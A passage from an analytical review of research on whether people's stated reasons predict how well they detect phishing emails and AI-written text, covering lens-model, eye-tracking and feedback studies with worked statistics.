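A reader who kept every email would be ignoring personalisation, yet their accuracy would differ by 58 points between emails with and without it. A reader who relied only on personalisation would have a gap of under 20 points. The students' gap was 23 points, the same as for someone who keeps 70% of emails at random. This doesn't prove that the students ignored personalisation, but the figures are not evidence that they used it. Parsons and colleagues acknowledged that the unequal mix of genuine and phishing emails made those without personalisation harder to judge, and that they could not isolate the influence of a single cue from their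 results.

Deleting emails for language errors may even be linked to lower accuracy. Students were right about only 43% of the emails they deleted for this reason, compared with 55% of the rest, although phishing emails had more errors and students should probably have done well by relying on them. The largest gap was for importance, with 75% correct on important emails and 46% on others, but people may delete an unimportant newsletter without doubting that it is real.

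The method can still show which emails people handle badly, which helps in planning a course. To measure how much people rely on a cue, researchers would need to compare how often people delete phishing emails with and without it, and do the same for genuine emails.

The lens model described earlier avoids some of these problems because it predicts the verdicts themselves. Molinaro and Bolton (2018), in *Evaluating the applicability of the double system lens model*, applied it to ten students who had sorted a department chair's emails into "keep" and "suspicious". They analysed 38 emails, 18 of them phishing, and coded each for eight cues. The table compares their results with Hartwig and Bond's estimates for lies.

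| Measure | Lies | Phishing, average of ten students | Phishing, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability of deception | 0.36 | 0.92 | same for all |
| Predictability of judgments | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.92 |
| Matching | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.78 to 1.00 |
| Accuracy (correlation) | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.49 to 1.00 |

The biggest difference is that the cues in these emails predicted phishing far better than behaviour predicts lying, which gave readers much more room to succeed. The least accurate student would have improved from 0.49 to about 0.60 with perfect matching, or to about 0.78 with perfectly predictable judgments. That student apparently had more to gain from applying the current cues consistently than from learning better ones.

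These emails were probably easier to judge than those in a real inbox, because the phishing emails had five of the cues on average and the genuine ones had two. Estimating eight weights from 38 emails also inflates the predictability figures, so even random verdicts would have a predictability of about 0.46.

Among these emails, missing details about the signer had the largest weight for predicting phishing (0.54), followed by missing logos (0.40) and links that hid their address behind text (0.35). Language errors had a weight of only 0.03, though they may still have been more common in the phishing emails, because a weight measures what a cue adds once the others are known. Three students relied heavily on language errors in their verdicts, with weights between 0.42 and 0.56, but their accuracy was close to average.

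The weights are harder to interpret for the most accurate students. Two made no mistakes, so the model gave them exactly the weights that best predict phishing, and it would have done so however they reached their verdicts. A student who looked only at the sender's address, which was not among the eight cues, could have got the same weights. All ten students explained their decisions aloud, but Molinaro and Bolton analysed only their verdicts, so the study does not measure self-insight.

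Kang, Shonman and colleagues, in *Understanding Security Behavior of Real Users*, ran a similar sorting task with 146 people online and fitted a separate regression to each person's verdicts. Poor design had the largest average weight, at about 1.0, followed by a suspicious sender name at about 0.5. A mismatched link had a slightly negative weight, between −0.32 and −0.09, so it made people no more suspicious on average. The individual weights are rough because each person sorted only 40 emails, but the result for links fits Jayatilaka's finding that few people check where links lead. A conference abstract, *Surface vs semantic feature priority in phishing email judgments*, also reports that visible features predict people's judgments. Its model used only whether an email had links to act on and whether its structure was abnormal, and it correctly predicted 65% of judgments about authenticity.

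People who say they judge emails by appearance may therefore really do so. In lie detection, people most often name a poor cue but seem to react to better ones. With phishing, many people seem to both name and use appearance, while neglecting the stronger evidence in the link. This comparison is tentative because the data on people's stated reasons and the data on how much each cue influences judgments come from different people.

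### How a sound reason goes stale

A cue stays valid only while attackers can't easily remove it. Language errors were a fairly useful sign of phishing when many attackers wrote poor English, but attackers can now correct their text with a language model with almost no effort.

The security company Barracuda and researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago used detectors for AI-written text to study malicious and unsolicited emails from 2022 to 2025. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that AI wrote 51% of spam by April 2025, but only 14% of business email compromise attacks, which typically ask a senior employee to transfer money. The AI-written emails had fewer grammatical errors and a more formal style than human-written ones, but were no more or less urgent. The study's lead author told TechRepublic, in *AI Now Creates 51%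 of Spam*, that attackers were using AI mainly to get past spam filters and reduce errors. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, adds that such emails can retain subtle imperfections that make them seem authentic.

A made-up example shows how this affects readers' reasons. Suppose that, among 100 phishing and 100 genuine emails, an error appears in 60% of the phishing emails written by people, none of those written by AI, and 5 of the genuine emails.

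| Share of phishing written by AI | Phishing emails with an error | Chance that an email with an error is phishing | Chance that an email without an error is phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 100 | 92% | 30% |
| Half | 30 of 100 | 86% | 42% |
| 90% | 6 of 100 | 55% | 50% |

When AI writes half of all phishing emails, and writes them without errors, an error is still a sound reason for suspicion, but it exposes only half as many phishing emails as before. Good writing loses value sooner as a reason for trust. People who judge emails by their writing can therefore describe their method accurately even as it gradually stops working.

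It is unclear how much AI has weakened writing errors as a sign of phishing. Barracuda compared AI-written attacks with human-written ones, but the usefulness of errors as a sign depends on how phishing compares with genuine mail. If honest senders also use AI to correct their writing, errors will become rarer in genuine emails too, and those that remain in phishing could still help people detect it. Ribeiro's respondents, who often cited careless writing, answered in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

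Training still teaches people to treat language errors as a sign of phishing. A quiz that participants took for *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, published in 2026, counts such errors as more likely in phishing than in genuine emails. That may still be true on average, but a reader who learns only this could easily draw the more dangerous conclusion that a well-written email is safe.

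Personalisation could lose its value in the same way. One student in Jayatilaka's study trusted emails that used the recipient's name because attackers "probably wouldn't have time to go target me specifically". Language models have removed much of that time constraint. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) automatically searched the web for information about university email users and generated personalised messages for about $0.03 each. In an experiment with about 7,700 recipients, the click rate was 10.0% for these messages and 3.9% for generic phishing.

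Attackers may not yet personalise phishing emails widely. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) examined 3,937 reported emails that language models had classified as spear phishing (phishing aimed at particular people). The models classified only 8.6% of them as personalised, compared with at least 75% of the emails the researchers generated from social media data. Personalisation may therefore still be more common in genuine mail, but looking for it gives little protection against an attacker who spends three cents to add it.

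A link's destination should remain a valid cue for longer than poor writing, because better writing does not change where the link leads. But attackers can still register an address that closely resembles a company's, send from an account they have broken into, or leave out links and ask for a reply. Some students in Jayatilaka's study felt safer when an email contained no links.

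## Whether the cues readers name predict which phishing emails they catch

Many people can name a valid phishing cue, such as a strange sender address, but an employer can use this to predict who will catch phishing only if those who name the cue also catch more phishing emails. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)*, Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2024) collected reasons and decisions from the same people and used an eye tracker to record where they looked.

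### An inbox with four unannounced phishing emails

Zhuo and colleagues asked 115 university students and staff to play an office worker who handles email for a virtual reality club. Participants had 15 minutes to answer queries and collect budget figures from an inbox of 20 or 30 emails. Four were phishing emails. One asked for credit card details, one imitated a Google Docs sharing notice, one asked for a university login, and one had a malicious attachment and a sender name that seemed familiar. In the instructions, the researchers asked participants to report anything suspicious but did not mention phishing.

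The study counted a phishing email as missed if the participant entered their details on the fake website or clicked the attachment, and as caught otherwise. This can overstate detection, since people could trust an email and still ignore it. In 14 cases, people who had not fallen for an email later rated it trustworthy. Participants missed 310 of the 460 phishing emails, or 67%, and only one person caught all four.

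Afterwards, still without knowing what the study was about, participants went back over the four phishing emails and four genuine ones. For each, they ticked the parts they had paid attention to, rated how trustworthy the email was and explained the rating. Participants who more often reported paying attention to the sender's address fell for fewer phishing emails (correlation −0.260). Reported attention to other parts of the email, such as the links, did not significantly predict how many they fell for.

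The eye tracker produced usable data for 78 participants. For each one, the researchers counted the phishing emails in which the person looked at the sender's name and address for at least two seconds. This count correlated at −0.362 with the number of phishing emails the person fell for.

Gaze had the stronger correlation, but it may not predict catches better than people's reports do, because the two correlations come from different samples and their approximate 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (−0.42 to −0.08 for reports, −0.54 to −0.15 for gaze). Zhuo and colleagues did not correlate the two measures with each other, so we can't tell from these correlations how accurately people reported where they had looked.

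Both correlations would probably be stronger in a longer test. If everyone had been equally likely to fall for each email, luck alone would have produced about three quarters of the variation in people's totals. That leaves a reliability of roughly 0.24, so even a perfect measure of people's habits would be expected to correlate with their totals at no more than about 0.49. Compared with that limit, −0.260 is a respectable result. But the totals count only phishing emails, so people who check senders may just be more cautious in general.

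### What a report of checking the sender is worth

The same reports also bear on individual decisions. Participants said they had paid attention to the sender's address in 64% of the cases they caught and 36% of the cases they missed. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the report points to a catch:

0.64 / 0.36 ≈ 1.8.

A ratio of 1 would make the report worthless as evidence. Participants caught 150 phishing emails and missed 310, so the odds of a catch before hearing the report were 150/310, or 0.48. Multiplying these odds by the ratio of 1.8 gives about 0.86, which is a probability of 0.86/1.86, or 46%.

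The calculation is easier to see with counts. If the percentages apply to all 460 cases, they work out roughly as follows.

| Participant's report | Caught | Missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid attention to the sender's address | 96 | 112 | 46% |
| Did not report this | 54 | 198 | 21% |
| All cases | 150 | 310 | 33% |

People who reported checking the address were about twice as likely to have caught the email as those who didn't, but most who reported checking still missed it. Raising the probability that someone caught the email from 33% to 90% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 19.

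These figures combine four emails of very different difficulty. The next table applies the ratio of 1.8 to each email separately.

| Phishing email | Share of people who caught it | Chance of a catch if the person reports checking the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Request for credit card details | 70% | 81% |
| Google Docs sharing notice | 30% | 43% |
| Request for university login | 18% | 28% |
| Attachment from a familiar name | 12% | 20% |

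The same report would therefore mean a probable catch for the credit card email and a probable miss for the attachment. The ratio may also differ between emails, and pooling them can create a link that exists for none of them. Suppose that 70% of people reported checking the sender of the credit card email and 35% did so for each of the others, whether or not they caught it. The pooled figures would then be 54% for catches and 39% for misses, a ratio of 1.4, even though the ratio for each email would be 1.

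In this study, the bias may well be in the opposite direction. People who distrusted the credit card email mostly objected to the request, while for the other three emails they most often objected to the sender's address. If fewer people checked the sender of the easiest email, the pooled ratio understates how well reporting a sender check predicts detection. The correlation of −0.260 avoids this problem because everyone received the same four emails.

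Memory errors could also have inflated the ratio. After the session, people reported what they had looked at, and someone who had distrusted an email might easily have assumed they had checked its sender. Such guesses are unlikely to explain the whole link, because in the gaze data, people who looked at senders for longer also fell for fewer emails.

### Good reasons that come too late

The written explanations are harder to use than the ticked boxes. Participants rated a phishing email untrustworthy in 161 cases, but in 86 of these they had already fallen for it. The table shows how often they gave each of five reasons for distrust.

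| Reason for distrust | Cases caught | Cases missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender not trusted | 32 | 51 | 39% |
| Asks for sensitive information | 29 | 7 | 81% |
| Conflicts with known information | 28 | 9 | 76% |
| Suspicious language | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| Link or attachment behaved unexpectedly | 0 | 21 | 0% |
| All cases of distrust | 75 | 86 | 47% |

Distrust of the sender was the most common of these reasons, but more of the people who gave it had missed the email than had caught it. The address was a sound reason for distrust, but many of those who missed the email may have noticed it only when they saw the email again, or started to wonder about it only after a link did something odd.

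The table also partly reflects which emails prompted which reasons. The credit card email accounted for over half of all catches, and it was the one people most often distrusted for requesting sensitive information. Most objections to the sender concerned the other three emails, which people caught only 20% of the time on average. A 39% catch rate may therefore be better than usual for those emails. To tell whether one reason is better than another, researchers would have to compare people who gave different reasons for the same email.

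The researchers then revealed which emails were phishing and asked people why they had fallen for them. In 94 cases, people said they had trusted the sender, but they had looked at the sender's details for more than two seconds in only 10 of those cases. It is unclear whether all 94 cases had eye-tracking data. If only 68% did, as in the whole sample, the proportion would still be only 16% (10 of about 64).

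This gap doesn't prove that people invented the reason. Zhuo and colleagues chose two seconds because recognising a word takes about 0.4 seconds and a sender line or web address usually contains several words. Recognising a familiar two-word name would take less than a second. Many people said they hadn't checked the address on the attachment email because they had seen the sender's name before. "I trusted the sender" may therefore be accurate, and that trust would explain why they barely looked.

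Time pressure, another common explanation, fits the results less well. People blamed it in 69 cases, but participants randomly given 20 emails fell for slightly more phishing on average (2.79) than those given 30 (2.60), even though they spent longer on each phishing email (about 27 seconds compared with 19). Participants may have blamed time pressure because it is a plausible cause of mistakes, much as Nisbett and Wilson's film viewers blamed the noise of a power saw. However, both groups had the same 15-minute limit and rated their workload similarly, so time pressure could have harmed both equally.

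### Whether better detectors name different kinds of cue

Other researchers have compared the kinds of cues that more and less skilled readers name. Ackerley, Morrison and colleagues (2022), in *Errors, Irregularities, and Misdirection*, had 145 people judge five phishing and five genuine emails, then asked them in one open question which features had helped them decide. Two raters sorted the answers into seven types, including the sender, the links, urgent requests and the look of the email.

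The researchers compared these answers with people's results on EXPERTise 2.0, a set of tasks meant to measure skill with cues through behaviour. The 39 people in the high-skill group and the 50 in the low-skill group named similar types of cue (χ² = 3.78, p = 0.707). With seven types and two groups, chance alone would produce an average χ² of 6, so the data show no sign of a difference. The comparison did not include the other 56 participants, because they scored neither the highest nor the lowest possible on a separate reasoning test.

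This result is weaker evidence about catching phishing than it first appears, because the comparison was with the skill measure rather than with the accuracy of people's verdicts. The measure did not clearly predict accuracy. The high-skill group got 79% of verdicts right and the low-skill group 75%, not a significant difference.

The skill measure also did not test whether people relied on valid cues. In one task, people rated how much each of ten features had influenced a decision, and their score depended on how widely the ratings varied. Someone who rated a logo as highly influential and the sender's address as not at all influential could score as well as someone who did the reverse. Ackerley and colleagues dropped two tasks that did require people to recognise suspicious emails or features, because those tasks did not distinguish between the groups.

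Because Ackerley and colleagues asked about all ten emails at once, their reasons data also can't be matched to verdicts on particular emails. Someone who answered "the sender" might have used it on one email or on all ten. The researchers acknowledged this problem but thought asking after every email would demand too much of participants.

*The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* (Nasser, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared the cues students named with how well they detected phishing. Fifty students sorted emails on one screen while directing simulated trains on another. They then chose which cue (sender, subject, link or text) had most influenced them when they found an email suspicious, and which when they found one trustworthy. Neither choice differed significantly between students who scored above and below the median on detection. Students with higher EXPERTise scores detected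 phishing better, but they did not choose significantly different cues either.

The study was too small to rule out a useful link. For suspicious emails, the association between the cue students chose and their performance was 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.105). A real link of that size would be substantial, but with 50 students and four options, chance alone typically produces a value around 0.25. Nasser and colleagues also warn that some answers were too rare for the test to be reliable, and that choosing from a list may encourage people to rationalise.

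Even a much larger study might find little relationship between the cues readers name and the phishing emails they catch if it recorded only the type of cue and not how readers interpreted it. To use the sender's address well, a reader has to know that it matters, look at it and interpret it correctly. A reader who answers "sender" has shown at most that they know the address matters.

### Knowing which cues matter

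Most of Zhuo's participants could find a suspicious cue once they knew the emails were phishing. The researchers gave them paper copies and asked them to circle anything suspicious. Between them, 102 people examined 408 copies, found at least one suspicious cue in 383 (94%), and circled the sender in 290. Yet participants had fallen for about two thirds of the same emails when they saw them in the inbox.

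Being able to name a cue is clearly not enough to catch phishing, but the exercise probably overstated how much people knew. They already knew that every copy was phishing and only had to find something wrong with it. The exercise included no genuine emails, so we can't tell whether people would have found just as many faults in those.

General knowledge of security is a similarly limited predictor. In *The Geometry of Suspicion*, Di Nocera, Arciulo and colleagues (2026) gave 30 people a 30-question true-or-false security test before they judged 106 emails, 32 of them phishing. People with higher scores caught more of the phishing emails (r = 0.47), but their scores did not significantly predict d′, which measures how well they told phishing from genuine emails. Knowledge may have made them more inclined to suspect emails without making them much better at judging them. It may also have improved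 their judgment by an amount that a study of 30 people could easily miss, especially since the average score was already 26.5 out of 30.

### Looking at a cue

People often don't check cues they recognise as important. In Zhuo's study, participants circled the hidden address behind a link on 83 of the paper copies, but during the inbox task, without a prompt, they hovered over a link and looked at its address only twice. They reported the email both times, but two cases are far too few to establish how well hovering works.

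More participants looked at the visible text or button that covered a link, and those who looked at it more often tended to fall for more phishing emails, with a correlation of 0.258. People generally look at a button before they click it, so they may have looked because they already intended to click.

In *Forest or trees?*, Conway, Yu and colleagues (2025) showed 87 people blurred emails to make it easier to measure where they looked. Each email had eight labelled parts, such as the logo, greeting and sender's address. Participants clicked on a part to make it legible, could read only one part at a time, and then judged whether the email was phishing. They correctly identified 81% of the phishing emails in the analysis.

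Which parts of the emails people opened, how often and for how long did not predict how many phishing emails they caught. Participants opened the sender's address in about three quarters of the phishing emails. Their average accuracy was 75% when they opened it and 97% when they did not. On these figures, opening the address has a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.7 for catching the email, so it is slight evidence that the person missed it.

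This is the opposite of what Zhuo and colleagues found, but the two results may be compatible. Conway's participants knew that they were looking for phishing. If the subject line or text showed that an email was phishing, they had no need to open the address, and those who did open it were probably less certain or judging a harder email. Across all emails, participants took longer and opened more parts before wrong decisions than before correct ones. Zhuo's participants had not been warned about phishing, so those who looked at the sender for a long time may have been the ones who had become suspicious.

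The labels in Conway's study could also have prompted people to open the address when they would normally ignore it. People were not asked for their reasons, so the study does not test whether those who say they rely on the sender are more accurate. But it does mean that even people who truthfully report having looked at the sender can be better or worse at detecting phishing, depending on why they looked.

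### Reading a cue correctly

Conway and colleagues suggest another explanation for their result, that people knew the sender's address mattered but couldn't interpret it. Some of the addresses contained swapped letters or strange domains, which security courses teach people to look for. The results can't separate this explanation from the effect of uncertainty.

Zhuo's study has clearer signs of misreading. Many participants looked at the web address in the browser after clicking a link, but doing so had almost no correlation (0.063) with whether they fell for phishing. The fake Google page used the domain docs-google.online, while the real domain is docs.google.com. Someone could see "docs" and "google" in the fake address, feel reassured, and truthfully say they had checked it.

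Participants were also inconsistent about what they treated as sensitive information. Many distrusted the request for a credit card number, but far fewer objected to the requests for Google and university passwords. Someone could therefore truthfully say that they watch out for emails that ask for sensitive information and still fall for one that asks for their work password.

Readers' mentions of urgency were split almost evenly between trust and suspicion. In *Engineered Persuasion*, 52.4% of the mentions of urgency or pressure that expressed a clear attitude were positive and 47.6% were negative, so knowing only that someone mentioned urgency or pressure would barely help predict their decision.

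How people interpret a cue may depend heavily on their work. *User Context* (Greene, Steves and colleagues, 2018) studied simulated phishing emails sent to about 70 staff at a US government research institution. Staff knew such exercises took place but not when. After each of three exercises in 2016, the researchers surveyed them anonymously about why they had or hadn't clicked. People interpreted the same cues differently depending on how well the email's story matched their work. Those who clicked worried about failing to respond to a real request, while those who didn't click worried about consequences such as downloading malware.

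Someone who pays invoices all day, for instance, might see an urgent invoice as routine, while a colleague who never handles them finds it bizarre. The colleague would give a better reason and avoid the attack, but might do no better with a fake message about their own work. Greene and colleagues could not test this because they deliberately did not track individuals from one exercise to the next. The timing of the survey may also have exaggerated the contrast, because people who clicked received it immediately, while the others received it a week later and had more time to forget their reasons.

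## Reasons for thinking a text was written by AI

A reader who suspects that AI wrote a text usually has only the writing to judge, with no link or sender's address to check. Readers also rarely learn whether they were right. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, does not establish whether reviewers who call a book AI-written are recognising AI text or misjudging human authors. In an experiment, researchers can tell readers the answer after each guess and see whether their accuracy and reasons improve.

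### Reasons that fit the verdict but not the text

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) reports three main experiments in which 4,000 people judged whether short self-descriptions were written by a person or by AI. Half the texts came from real profiles on Airbnb, a dating site and a marketplace for freelancers. OpenAI's early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 wrote the rest after further training on such profiles. Participants were right 50% to 52% of the time. Accuracy was no higher when the researchers offered a bonus for correct answers or told people after each text whether they had been right.

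Halfway through the study, participants explained one of their judgments. Two researchers sorted 800 of the explanations and found that 40% referred to content, 28% to grammar and 24% to tone. Participants took family details, life experiences and first-person speech as signs of a human author. They disagreed about errors, which they took as a sign of AI in 7% of explanations and of a human author in 5%.

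Jakesch and colleagues then used the same features in two regressions, one to predict readers' suspicion and the other to predict who wrote the text.

| Feature | Change in odds that readers suspected AI | Change in odds that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | +10.5% | +23.3% |
| Repetition | +8.3% | +47.0% |
| Grammatical problems | +4.8% | −14.9% |
| Long words | +3.4% | −21.7% |
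| Contractions | −5.3% | +13.4% |
| First-person pronouns | −7.5% | no clear change |
| Family words | −9.0% | no clear change |

As a group, these readers described their own habits fairly well. They said that family details and first-person speech seemed human, and they were less suspicious of texts that contained them. But neither feature was related to whether a person or an AI wrote the text. The readers' mistakes therefore came more from relying on uninformative cues than from a lack of self-insight.

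Readers' reasons may have matched their verdicts less closely than it appears, because the researchers used the explanations as a starting point when choosing features to test. The features also predicted only 57.6% of verdicts on new texts, so most of what influenced any one reader remains unexplained. Some reasons did not match the verdicts. For example, a few people said unusual words suggested a human author, but readers overall were more suspicious of texts with rare word pairs.

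Better cues were available. Another 1,300 people marked which texts seemed nonsensical or repetitive, without having to guess who wrote them. A rule that labeled a text as AI-written if at least a third of its raters marked it would have been right 58.8% of the time. That accuracy is still poor, which suggests that these texts contained few cues people could have learned from feedback.

### Writing to suit the reader

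Readers who share mistaken ideas about AI writing are easy to fool. Jakesch and colleagues generated many new self-descriptions with the same language models, scored how human each would seem using classifiers trained on earlier participants' verdicts, and kept texts from the top fifth. New participants judged 65.7% of these texts human, compared with 51.7% of texts by real people and 51.6% of ordinary AI texts. Their d′, a measure of detection, was about −0.36 for telling the selected AI texts from human ones, so they would have done better by reversing their verdicts.

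The researchers picked outputs that suited readers' expectations, such as one beginning "I am a mother of three and a grandmother of two", but the language models had not become any better at writing. One of the classifiers used features that the researchers had developed partly from people's explanations, and another learned from people's verdicts alone. Someone who wants to deceive readers can therefore exploit their habits without asking for their reasons, and a developer who trains a model on the criteria raters name could exploit those habits by accident.

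Expert readers' reasons can also help make AI text more like human text. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) asked 19 language-model researchers and practitioners to judge whether texts in nine languages were written by humans or AI. The readers were right 87.6% of the time, and said that the human texts had more concrete detail, cultural nuance and variety. Prompts that explained such differences partly or fully closed the gap between AI and human texts in more than half of cases.

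### Readers who use language models often

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had five expert readers judge 300 English non-fiction articles, half of them AI-written, and write a paragraph explaining each verdict. On the first 60 articles, the experts caught 93% of the AI texts on average and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones. Four other readers, who never used language models or didn't use them for writing, caught 57% and wrongly flagged about 52%. These four were nearly as confident, with an average rating of 4.0 out of 5 compared with the experts' 4.4.

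The experts named particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", whereas the less accurate readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. Those readers also took a neutral tone as a sign of AI and expected people to write more grammatically than AI. Across all 300 articles, 53% of the experts' explanations mentioned vocabulary, 36% sentence structure, 25% grammar or punctuation and 24% originality.

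However, the study doesn't show that frequent use makes people this accurate. The first expert stood out in a pilot group of five. Russell and colleagues then recruited ten frequent users who had edited AI text and worked as writers or editors, and tested them on five articles that most of the pilot group had misjudged. Five of the ten passed, and four of those then scored at least 90% on the full set of 60. The experts were therefore selected for their accuracy, and one of the four poor readers also used language models every day. But the experts' accuracy wasn't just luck, because their majority vote misjudged only one of the next 240 articles.

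### Whether the named signs held up

The later articles came from other models or were attempts to disguise the AI's style. The table shows the share of AI articles caught, with false alarms in brackets, for the majority vote and for the two experts who had the most trouble.

| AI articles written by | Majority of five | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% (0%) | 97% (0%) | 87% (7%) |
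| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% (0%) | 80% (30%) | 100% (0%) |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% (0%) | 87% (10%) | 93% (0%) |
| o1-pro | 97% (0%) | 90% (10%) | 17% (0%) |
| o1-pro, told to avoid AI signs | 100% (0%) | 87% (10%) | 0% (3%) |

Paraphrasing did not remove the vocabulary that experts named. They mentioned it in 88% of their explanations for paraphrased articles, compared with 70% for the originals. GPT-4o paraphrased the articles sentence by sentence and may well have added more of the words it uses often. A human editor might have removed them.

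For the final test, Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list the signs they looked for, compiled a guidebook from the lists, and told o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, to write articles that avoided those signs. The experts cited vocabulary in 42% of correct explanations for these articles, down from 57% for o1-pro's ordinary articles, and were less confident. Four of the five still caught most of the AI articles. The model had not removed every sign on the list, and the experts noticed others, such as its frequent use of titles like "Dr." and "Prof." They may also have been using cues they had never listed. Russell and colleagues did not use the verdicts to estimate which cues the experts relied on, so their study can't separate these explanations.

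The experts' stated reasons were most revealing when the experts failed. Annotator 3 started to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and mentioned formality in 67% of explanations for o1-pro's ordinary articles and 83% for the disguised ones. Anyone reading those explanations could have spotted the mistake. Annotator 2, who relied heavily on AI vocabulary, did worse with Claude, an Anthropic model that overuses different words. A reason that helps identify one model's writing can therefore mislead when applied to another's.

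Giving GPT-4o a guidebook of the experts' reasons gave it little of their skill. Without the guidebook, it caught 71% of the AI articles when asked to act as a detector, with 7% false alarms. With the guidebook and an instruction to explain its answer, it caught 78%, with 11% false alarms. It still missed nearly all the disguised articles.

### Which reasons went with correct guesses

*Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) recorded which reasons went with correct verdicts, something neither Jakesch's study nor Russell's shows directly. Students in two sections of a university AI course read a passage one sentence at a time and tried to say where an AI system had taken over from a human author. They chose a reason from a list or wrote their own. A guess at the exact sentence earned five points, a later guess earned one point less for each sentence of delay, and an earlier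 guess earned nothing.

Players did best when they said a sentence was irrelevant, contradicted an earlier one or violated common sense. They averaged about 2.5 points when they gave any of these reasons, compared with 1.78 when they cited bad grammar, the least reliable reason. This fits Jakesch's finding that grammatical problems mislead readers. The better reasons require a reader to follow what the text means, for example to notice that the cook in a recipe cracks the eggs after whisking them.

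But the scoring may explain part of this difference. A sentence can contradict an earlier one only if there is enough earlier text, so players probably gave that reason later in a passage, when a guess is worth more. If the switch is equally likely to come at any sentence from the second to the tenth, or not at all, a blind guess earns 0.5 points on average at the second sentence and 1.5 at the sixth or later. This one-point difference is larger than the difference between the best and worst reasons. The type of text may also matter, since recipes produced more common-sense errors than news or stories and were slightly easier to judge.

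The list may also have made players' reasons seem more definite than they were. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), interrogators explained their verdicts in their own words, and many reported only a gut feeling, such as "can just tell".

### Tests with newer models

The models that Jakesch and Dugan tested are long out of date, and some of the signs their readers could have used have faded. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) compared answers from GPT-4 and GPT-5 to questions about short stories. More than 3,800 people each saw a human answer beside an AI answer, picked out the human or the AI one as instructed, and explained their choice. The researchers examined 12 features, such as length, typos and punctuation, and measured separately which ones distinguished AI answers from human ones, which were related to people's choices, and which people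 named in their explanations.

| Measure | GPT-4 answers | GPT-5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a statistical model using the features | 98% | 93% |
| Readers' d′, finding the AI answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| Readers' d′, finding the human answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| Match between used and valid cues, finding the AI answer | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Match between used and valid cues, finding the human answer | 0.70 | 0.35 |

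Readers were good at identifying GPT-4's answers when they assumed the longer answer was the AI's. GPT-5's answers were closer in length to human ones, while punctuation and typos became more informative. Typos were a sign of a human author, though people still treat them as a sign of phishing. A statistical model distinguished GPT-5's answers from human ones with high accuracy, which shows that the answers still contained plenty of valid cues, but readers no longer used them well.

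Zhao and colleagues also found that people's explanations matched the features behind their choices better than GPT-5's explanations matched its own, although GPT-5 was much more accurate, with a d′ of about 2.

Some readers can still name useful signs in recent models' writing. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas, 2026), one reader correctly judged 108 of 120 introductions to research articles, relying mostly on how each introduction built its argument. A separate analysis supports this reason. The most common sequence of three argumentative steps appeared in 25% of the human introductions but 57% of those that GPT-5.5 wrote from a basic prompt. One reader's result shows that the task is possible, but not how many people could do it.

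Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) used AI models as the readers in *Frontier models need only one text*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English human texts. In their explanations, the models cited hedged claims as a sign of AI and precise factual detail as a sign of human ideas, which agrees with earlier research. Text from current models therefore still contains signs that a reader could name.

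An accurate detector can give a reason that hardly affects its verdict. For 9.5% of the texts written entirely by humans, the explanations from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text was older than language models. When Desai and colleagues replaced every year mentioned in 190 dated documents with 2026, at most four of Opus 5.5's verdicts on who wrote the prose changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice.

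Some giveaways last longer than others. Russell's experts said that AI text tended to avoid dashes, but by late 2026 the detectors were citing dashes with spaces around them as typical of Claude. This cue distinguishes Claude from other companies' models, but not necessarily from people. Stock names have lasted longer. One of Russell's experts noticed that AI articles kept using the same names, and 63% of the GPT-4o articles included an Emily or a Sarah. The detectors still noticed stock names in news articles by Google's Gemini.

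### Feedback, exposure and stable cues

Two studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, and their results differed. Feedback made no difference in Jakesch's experiment. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers judged 17 pairs of texts, each with one human text and one by GPT-4o. Those who were told the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others. The feedback group's accuracy rose during the session, and the group without feedback was least accurate when most confident.

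Feedback also changed which cues people used. Participants tended to assume that the more readable text was human, although they found the AI text more readable in about 70% of pairs. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were almost eight times higher when the human text seemed more readable. With feedback, they were about three times higher, so people had learned to rely less on this misleading cue. Milička and colleagues did not ask for written reasons, so we don't know whether participants could have described what they had learned.

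Feedback may have worked better here because participants could compare two texts side by side, or because GPT-4o's style was easier to learn than that of the models Jakesch used. Dugan's players saw the answer after every round, but only one of the two course sections improved with practice. That section also had a detailed guide and earned course credit for high scores, so it is unclear from the study which of these helped.

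No study here isolates the effect of exposure to AI writing. In Milička's experiment, how often people used AI did not predict their accuracy. Russell's experts had used language models a lot, but they were also professional writers and editors who had passed an accuracy test. They got no feedback during the study, but they had probably had some before it, from editing text they knew was AI-written.

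Valid cues seem to matter most, because experience and feedback can't help a reader find signs that aren't there. Wang's experts were right every time on Russian news but only about half the time on Arabic dialect tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. Zhao's comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5 comes closest to isolating a change in cues, since the task stayed the same while the AI's writing changed.

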